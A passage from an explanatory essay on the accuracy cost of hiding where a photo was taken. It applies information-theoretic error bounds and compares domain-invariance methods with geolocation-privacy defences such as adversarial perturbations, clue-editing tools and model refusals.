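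The tram task has the same total leak as the roof task, but hiding the city lowers accuracy to at most 70% and preserves at most 0.4 of the 1 bit about the target. This is because the two cities within each country differ in tram tracks exactly as the two countries differ in tiled roofs, so the earlier results for roofs apply inside each country. In general, if the photo determines the country and the city, hiding the city destroys at least I(T;Y|C) bits about the target. This follows from applying the information bound inside each country.

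If the owner wants to hide the country as well, accuracy on the roof task falls to 70%. Hiding the city at the same time doesn't lower accuracy further, because g can relabel roofs the same way in both cities of a country.

The accuracy a task loses to privacy thus depends on how much it relies on location at the scales the owner wants to hide, so its total dependence on location is a poor guide to that loss. A task that relies on climate or national building styles may lose almost no accuracy when street-level location is hidden. Predicting land use may lose more, because land use can change from one street to the next.

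### Calculating the cost from labels

For a yes/no target, the argument behind the error floor extends to any number of places. Let b be the base rate in a place, meaning its share of "yes" cases. If the classifier answers "yes" for the same share p of photos everywhere, its error rate in that place is at least |b − p|. The average of these differences, with each place weighted by its share of the photos, is smallest when p is the median of the base rates, weighted the same way. The overall error rate under exact removal is therefore at least the average distance of the base rates from that median. If the photos determine both the target and the place, relabelling reaches this minimum.

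Suppose five equally common countries have tiled roofs in 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 10% of photos. These rates differ from their median of 50% by 40, 30, 0, 30 and 40 points, an average of 28 points, so hiding the country limits accuracy to 72%.

Anyone with labelled, geotagged photos can make this calculation, but it becomes unreliable when A is very precise, because each place then has few photos and the measured base rates differ by chance. If half of the roofs in every place were tiled and each place had ten photos, the measured rates would on average be about 12 points from 50%, and the calculation would give a loss of 12 points where there is none.

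### What must a general-purpose model reveal?

A general-purpose model has no single target, so the privacy funnel's lower bound on leakage applies. If photos determine which of the four cities they show, a representation that loses at most 0.1 bits about any possible task leaks at least 1.9 of the 2 bits about the city. The remaining uncertainty is at most 0.1 bits, so an observer could name the right city at least 95% of the time.

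The leak therefore approaches the full location as the representation preserves more of the image, but the floor stays at zero until nearly all of the image is preserved. Suppose a photo holds a million bits, two of which identify the city. A representation that keeps 999,999 bits must leak at least 1 bit about the city, but for one that keeps 999,000 bits, the floor is zero. A neural network's features keep far less of a photo than that, so the floor alone does not force a real model to reveal locations.

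There is stronger reason to expect a leak when a representation must support several tasks at once, because it then leaks at least as much as all the correct answers together reveal. Suppose that besides roofs there are four other features, such as road markings or types of fence, each present in 80% of photos from one country and 20% of those from the other, and that the five features are independent within each country. One feature reveals 0.278 bits about the country and lets it be guessed with 80% accuracy. All five together reveal 0.764 bits and raise the accuracy to 94%. Five more features that depend on the city in the way tram tracks do would reveal another 0.764 bits, for a total of 1.53 of the 2 bits.

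Each task in this example reveals little about location on its own, so someone who assessed them one at a time might approve them all. But a model that can describe the roofs, fences, plants and road markings in a photo provides the evidence used in geolocation, even if no one trained it to locate photos. Removing the location information therefore means losing some accuracy on those descriptions.

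### Training models to ignore the place

Researchers in domain adaptation and domain generalisation have trained models to ignore the origin of an image. Their aim is accuracy in new places, not privacy. Domain adaptation uses unlabelled data from the new place during training, while domain generalisation has to do without it. *WILDS* compared ordinary training with two methods that encourage invariance:

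- CORAL penalises differences between places in the means and covariances of a network's last-layer features.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs from place to place.

CORAL is closer to exact removal, but two groups with equal means and covariances can still be easy to tell apart. The table shows four of the comparisons. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across repeated training runs.

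| Task and change | Measure | Ordinary training, familiar conditions | Ordinary training, new conditions | CORAL, new conditions | IRM, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new camera traps | F1 averaged over species | 47.0 ± 1.4 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 15.1 ± 4.9 |
| Land use from satellite, later years | Accuracy in worst region (%) | 48.6 ± 0.9 | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 31.7 ± 1.2 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
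| Wealth from satellite, new countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
| Tumours in tissue, new hospitals | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 ± 5.2 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |

Ordinary training did much worse under new conditions in all four tasks, and neither CORAL nor IRM closed the gap. CORAL beat ordinary training by 1.8 points on the camera traps, but every other result in the last two columns was lower than ordinary training's. IRM scored less than half as high as ordinary training on the camera traps. For satellite images, most of the differences from ordinary training were small compared with the variation between runs.

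New places were not always inherently harder. For the two satellite tasks, the "familiar" column comes from models whose training data included images from the test conditions, and these models did much better on the same kind of test images. The camera-trap comparison is less direct because its familiar photos come from the cameras used in training. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), which uses the same benchmark, reports 243 camera locations for training and 48 others for the final test. The land-use task varies both time and region, so it does not isolate the effect of place.

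### Can the error floor explain these results?

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that when label proportions differ between the training data and the new data, making the features match across the two while keeping training error low raises the error on the new data. This is the error floor for domain adaptation again, with the old and new locations as the two groups.

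If deer appear in 80% of photos from an old camera and 20% from a new one, and the features have the same distribution at both, a classifier that is perfect on the old photos misclassifies at least 60% of the new ones. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states the weaker Jensen–Shannon version of this bound, which guarantees only that the error here is at least about 14%. Separate encoders for the two cameras do not help, because the argument depends only on the distribution of the features and the labels.

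Experiments on images of handwritten digits and house numbers fit this account. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports that during invariant training, accuracy on the new data rose quickly and later fell, while accuracy on the training data kept increasing. Accuracy on the new data fell more when the proportions of each digit differed more between the datasets.

The floor plausibly explains part of the camera-trap results, because the shares of species differ between locations. It can't explain the tumour results, because half of the tissue images in both the training and the test hospitals contain tumours, so the base-rate gap is zero and the floor forces no errors. CORAL's accuracy there was about 11 points below that of ordinary training, although both results varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. A cell-imaging task in the same benchmark gives a cleaner comparison.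 Every training batch contains each of 1,139 genetic treatments exactly once, so matching the batches does not conflict with their labels. CORAL's accuracy was 28.4%, against 29.9% for ordinary training, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 points.

One possible cause is that the method matches the wrong images. The 2019 paper gives an example in which the features and labels have the same distributions in both places, yet the two error rates add to 1. This happens if g gives tiled roofs in one country the same features as untiled roofs in the other. A classifier trained in the first country then gets every roof in the second wrong, even though the label shares don't make these errors unavoidable.

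Another possibility is that invariance between the training places may not extend to new ones. CORAL can align 243 cameras and still produce different features for photos from a camera with unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds or viewing angles. The error floor between old and new cameras would then not apply in full, because the features are not invariant between them. The method may also have had little effect. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty based on results from a separate set of unfamiliar data, and a weak penalty would give results close to ordinary training. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* addresses a further possibility, that invariance objectives are difficult to optimise alongside accuracy.

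Training a probe to predict the place from the features would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe could still identify the camera or country, the method had failed to remove the place, and the poor scores would be little evidence of how much exact removal reduces task performance. The published comparison reports only task scores. The benchmark also includes only datasets on which ordinarily trained models showed a large performance drop, so it does not show how place-invariant training would affect a typical image task.

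When label shares differ, the 2020 paper calls the combination of invariant features and low training error "fundamentally flawed". It instead matches feature distributions within each class. For a camera trap, photos of deer should have the same feature distribution at every site, and so should photos of foxes. This is the condition I(A;Z|Y) = 0 from the discussion of equalized odds, and it allows the features to leak up to I(A;Y) of information about the site. The features may reflect that a site has many deer, but they must not carry information about the site from vegetation or camera angle beyond what the species already provides.

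## What do current ways of hiding a photo's location achieve, and what do they cost?

People who post photos cannot control how others train models. They can alter a photo before posting, either by changing its pixels slightly or by editing the signs and objects that reveal the location. Otherwise, they depend on developers to make models decline to name the location.

Researchers usually judge these protections by how often a model still finds the right location. Lower accuracy can mean that the photo contains less information about location, or only that the model now misreads it. Suppose photos come equally often from two countries and a model names the right one 90% of the time. If a protection lowers this to 10%, the model's answers still carry 0.531 bits about the country, the same as before, because anyone who knows the model is usually wrong can choose the other country. The answers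 would carry no information only if accuracy were 50%. The effect is weaker with more countries. With ten equally common countries, an answer that is always wrong but otherwise random carries only 0.15 bits.

As with a probe, one model's accuracy can therefore fall a long way while the leak, I(A;Z), stays the same.

### Small changes to the pixels

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of small changes to an image, calculated to make a model misread it. In *GeoShield*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They don't have access to the internals of commercial models, so they calculate the pattern on three versions of CLIP, an open model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, and rely on the pattern also working on the commercial models.

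GeoShield first uses a commercial model, GPT-4o by default, to describe the photo without geographic clues. It then subtracts the description's vector from the photo's vector to estimate the photo's geographic content. The model also lists objects that might reveal the place, and an object detector finds them in the photo. An optimiser then adjusts the pixels over 200 steps, moving the photo's vector away from the geographic content and the listed objects and towards the neutral description. It works on the whole photo and on small patches at once, because patterns calculated at low resolution lose their effect on large photos.

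The subtraction assumes that geographic and other content are separate and additive, but a tiled roof belongs to both. If the neutral description mentions the tiles, the optimisation favours preserving a clue to the country. If the description omits them, the optimisation favours suppressing information that the roof task needs.

Perturbing street views from 88 countries reduced the share of GPT-4o's guesses within 1 km of the true location from 7.3% to 1.1%, and the share within 750 km from 73.4% to 17.5%. The perturbations had less effect on Google's Gemini 2.5, which was not used to design them. Its share of guesses within 1 km fell from 8.7% to 4.7%, and its share within 750 km fell from 79.2% to 59.1%.

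A later test of GeoShield found a much smaller effect. Liu and colleagues reported that it cut the share of GPT-4.1's guesses falling within 750 km of the true location from 78.0% to 20.9%. When Wang and colleagues tested it on the same model, also with street views from 88 countries, the share fell only from 77.8% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues' percentages suggest a sample of about 100 photos, which is too many for chance to explain the difference. A change in image size or model version might explain it.

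Wang and colleagues' own method, from September 2026, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The method adds noise to a compressed version of the photo, then removes it step by step. At each step, it adjusts the compressed version so that GeoCLIP, an open model that matches photos to GPS coordinates, associates it with a chosen false location. Two other terms in the objective keep surfaces smooth and edges in place. Protecting one photo takes about two minutes on a powerful consumer graphics card, compared with 38 seconds for GeoShield.

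The researchers tested three false locations on part of DoxBench, a benchmark of everyday photos. The table shows GPT-5's results as shares of all photos. "Usable answers" named a location the researchers could check.

| False location | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photos) | 20.0% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
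| Canberra | 0.0% | 20.7% | 68.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Beijing | 0.0% | 16.7% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| New Delhi | 3.3% | 23.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The perturbation nearly eliminated street-level guesses, but most guesses were still within 200 km of the true location. Every usable answer from GPT-5 was within 750 km, so none placed a photo in Australia, China or India. This does not show that the photos still revealed the country, because the question required an address with a US state abbreviation and ZIP code. Shi and colleagues also describe the benchmark as limited to California, where a guess of any large city would often be within 750 km.

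The street views are a better test of larger distances. On them, the share of GPT-5's guesses within 750 km fell from 79.8% to 62.6%, and the share within 1 km fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. The method may offer real protection against current models for someone hiding their street, but it does much less for someone hiding their country.

Perturbing a photo does not remove location information in the theorems' sense. Three expert raters gave the protected photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for similarity to the originals, so people can presumably still see the roofs, plants and road markings. If a person can tell from the perturbed photos whether each roof is tiled, the photos in the running example leak at least 0.278 bits about the country, whatever GPT-5 answers. The less visible a perturbation is, the stronger the evidence that the clues are still there. The perturbation in a posted photo also stays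 the same while models continue to change.

### Editing the clues

Two 2026 papers describe editing methods called *GeoCloak*. In one, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a model to list the clues in a photo and rate how precisely each one identifies the place. The method starts with the clues rated highest for their size, such as a small street sign. It can erase or replace an object, replace text, add a misleading object or change the background's style, and it can also add a perturbation. After each change, it checks that the main objects are the same and that CLIP still rates the photo as similar to the original. It stops when the model no longer names the right country, or after 20 rounds. The median cost per photo is 32 cents, and the median time is 8.3 minutes.

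Across 11 combinations of models and prompting methods, Wu and colleagues' method reduced average accuracy in naming the city from 41.2% to 9.9%, while GeoShield reduced it to 19.7%. On one of the four datasets, they also tested the parts of their method separately. Average accuracy was 24.1% without protection, 15.4% with perturbation alone, 5.1% with editing alone and 4.0% with both. The similarity check limited the strength of the perturbation, so perturbation could reduce accuracy further if the owner accepted more visible damage.

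Xu and colleagues, in the other paper, edit only one clue. OpenAI's o3 model chooses it, and an image editor produces three versions of the photo, in which it removes the clue, replaces it or adds a misleading one. The method keeps the version that moves o3's guess furthest. On the Doxing photos, the source of the DoxBench test above, the results for o3 were:

| Edit | Right country | Right city |
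|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% |
| Always remove | 95.6% | 22.1% |
| Always replace | 75.9% | 15.4% |
| Always add | 71.4% | 13.2% |
| Whichever moves the guess furthest | 72.2% | 9.4% |

These results show the difference between removing information and misleading a model. Removing information cannot lower the best possible accuracy below that of a guess made without the photo. If all the photos come from California, always guessing "United States" is 100% accurate for the country, so the edits that lowered o3's accuracy to about 72% must have misled it. Adding a clue may leave all the original clues visible. Removing a clue does delete information, but it had the smallest effect.

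The previous section's example of five features shows why deleting one clue achieves little. Deleting the roof leaves four features that still reveal 0.691 of the original 0.764 bits about the country, a drop of less than a tenth. But the best accuracy on the roof task falls from 100% to 74%, because an observer now has to guess the roof from the country that the other features suggest.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Erasing an object accounted for 37.3% of the edits that hid only the city, but 16.9% of those that hid the country. Hiding the country relied more on replacing text and took a median of five rounds instead of two. The researchers attribute this to clues about the country being spread more widely through a photo.

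Deleting a clue and replacing it also have different drawbacks. Viewers can see that text is missing from a blank sign, but they have no warning that a false sign is wrong. Similarly, marking a roof "ambiguous" preserved more information about it than relabelling it did, at the same accuracy.

Wang and colleagues offer editing to users who want to hide their region or country, since a perturbation strong enough to do this would visibly damage the photo. Their method repaints the most revealing parts of the scene with guidance from GeoCLIP. On street views, it lowered GPT-5's accuracy in naming the country from 85% to 49%. Ordinary repainting, without this guidance, lowered it to 40% but changed the scene more. They claim in the introduction that country accuracy fell to 20%, but the detailed results give that figure for ordinary repainting. The lowest figure for the guided method is 27%.

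### How much information do the edits remove?

Editing can remove information, but neither *GeoCloak* paper demonstrates exact removal. Exact removal would require every kind of edited photo to be equally common from every place, as in the relabelling of the roofs. The editing methods instead change each photo until a particular model's prediction is wrong, or choose the change that moves its prediction furthest.

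The choice of replacement can also reveal something about the location. Wu and colleagues give the method the photo's true location and instruct it to take replacements from a nearby region, so that they look plausible. If the false clues always came from a neighbouring country, they would still indicate the part of the world. Because the editor has access to the true location, the edited photo could contain more information about the place than the original did. The data processing inequality rules this out only if the editor works from the photo alone, or if the photo already determines the place.

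On street views from 60 cities, Xu and colleagues' edits lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in naming the city from 67.3% to 26.4%. If the cities are equally common, the calculation from the previous section implies that the model's answers carry at least 3.1 bits about the city before editing and at least 0.7 bits afterwards. The edited photos may leak much more than this minimum.

Wu and colleagues also trained two models on protected photos with known locations, which is similar to training a new probe on an edited representation.

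| Model | Original photos | Protected photos | Protected photos, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | 17.0% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.5% | 6.4% | 11.3% |

The figures show how often the models named the correct city. The improvement after training shows that the protected photos still contained location information that the models had not been using. The whole benchmark has only 1,779 photos, so the models probably had few examples to learn from, and a stronger model or a larger training set might recover more.

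### What do the usefulness scores measure?

All four papers report that their protected photos remain useful, but they measure different things:

| Paper | Measure of usefulness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Similarity of a model's descriptions before and after protection | 0.92 for meaning and 0.25 for shared phrases, each out of 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Human ratings, captions, object classification, detection of unsafe content | Classification unchanged at 50.0%, detection down from 85.7% to 84.3% |
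| Wu and colleagues | CLIP similarity, descriptions, human ratings | Similarity of 0.92 out of 1, overall quality 4.43 out of 5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Automatic image-quality scores, judgements by 20 people | People called 85.4% of edited photos natural, against 98.1% of originals |

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect on tasks, but they tested captioning and classification on photos from a general collection of everyday objects, and did not choose any of the tasks for a link with location. None of the papers reports how accurately anyone can still read the signs, identify the plants or classify the roofs in the protected photos, so the results don't show how protection affects the tasks that the bounds are about.

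Some of the scores hardly reflect such a loss. Wu and colleagues compared photos protected by their own method with photos protected by GeoShield. CLIP similarity was 0.92 for their method and 0.42 for GeoShield, and their two raters saw a large difference in quality. But BERTScore, which compares the meaning of descriptions, was almost the same for both, at 0.916 and 0.905. Since it barely changed despite such visible damage, it is unlikely to change much when one street name is altered.

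A different limitation of Xu and colleagues' automatic scores is that they don't compare a photo with the original. One of these scores was better for photos with a clue removed than for the originals (a median of 2.56 against 3.34, where lower is better). The human judges checked for visible flaws and physical plausibility but not geographic correctness, so they could give a perfect score to a photo in which every sign had been convincingly replaced.

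Similarity to the original is also a poor test of methods that choose small clues. Wu and colleagues' method selects the clues that reveal the most for their size, and its check protects the main objects, so the edits fall where a measure of overall similarity is least likely to detect them. A street sign may cover 1% of a photo and contain the whole answer to a question about the street's name. Losing the sign may not matter at all to the person who posted a family picture, and the similarity score may then reflect the loss quite well. The score may understate the loss for someone who uses the photos to map shops or record plants.

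Wu and colleagues also exclude photos dominated by a world-famous landmark, which make up 21% to 55% of each dataset. They reason that someone who photographs the Eiffel Tower probably wants people to know they are in Paris. This is sensible for a privacy tool, but it leaves out naming the landmark, the task that depends most on location.

A small reported loss in task performance is therefore consistent with the bounds. Perturbation can leave a human viewer able to do every task because it does not remove the location. Editing removes some of the location information, but the papers do not test the tasks most likely to suffer. A method would contradict the bounds only if it hid the place from every observer and still allowed more accuracy on a correlated task than the base rates permit.

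### Limiting what a model answers

A developer can also leave the photo unchanged and restrict the model's answers about it. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI and other major developers have made models refuse requests for a photo's location, and they found such refusals in GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude gave a location for 29.0% of direct requests for coordinates. In their main test on everyday photos, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every time, so a refusal policy protects people only from users of the models that enforce it. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-5's and Claude's refusals were unreliable.

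A refusal changes the output Ŷ but not the representation Z, so the model can still compute everything the photo reveals. As with demographic parity, restricting the output may be enough if nobody else has the photo, but a publicly posted photo is available to any other model.

Even refusals can reveal information about a photo's location. Wang and colleagues found that more than 94% of the refusals described the visual clues to the location in detail and withheld only the final answer. A reader can use clues such as tiled roofs and the language of the road signs to narrow down the location. A refusal can also reveal the location without describing any clues. If a model answered questions about photos from one country and refused them for another, the refusal would identify the country.

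Refusals also make low accuracy harder to interpret. In tests by Wu and colleagues, o3 named the right city for 46.9% of unprotected photos when asked directly, and for 38.1% when asked about clues first. They attribute most of the difference to refusals, which they counted as failures. Both tests used the same photos, so the lower figure does not mean the photos contained less information about location.

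A less drastic policy is to limit how precise an answer may be. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes and colleagues (2024) studied conversations in which a model discusses where a photo comes from. According to Xu and colleagues, that work emphasises the need to regulate disclosure at different geographic levels. For example, a model might name the country but not the city or street. This keeps some benefits of geolocation that a complete refusal would lose, such as help with navigation or disaster response.

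Whether such a limit works depends on the other answers the model gives. For answers U₁ to Uₙ about the same photo, the chain rule gives

I(A;U₁,…,Uₙ) = I(A;U₁) + I(A;U₂|U₁) + … + I(A;Uₙ|U₁,…,Uₙ₋₁).

How much leaks therefore depends on everything the model releases about the photo. In the example with two cities in each of two countries, suppose the only location a model gives is the country, but it also answers questions about tram tracks and four other features that depend on the city in the same way. An observer can then name the city correctly 94% of the time. Answers that are harmless separately can also reveal the location when combined, as with the two coins in the first section.

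To guarantee that people learn only the country, the developer has to treat all the answers together as a representation Z and ensure that Z doesn't reveal the city. The earlier bounds then apply, including the 70% limit on accuracy for tram tracks. If the model refuses only to name the city and answers everything else correctly, the other tasks keep their full accuracy, but people may still be able to infer the city from those answers.
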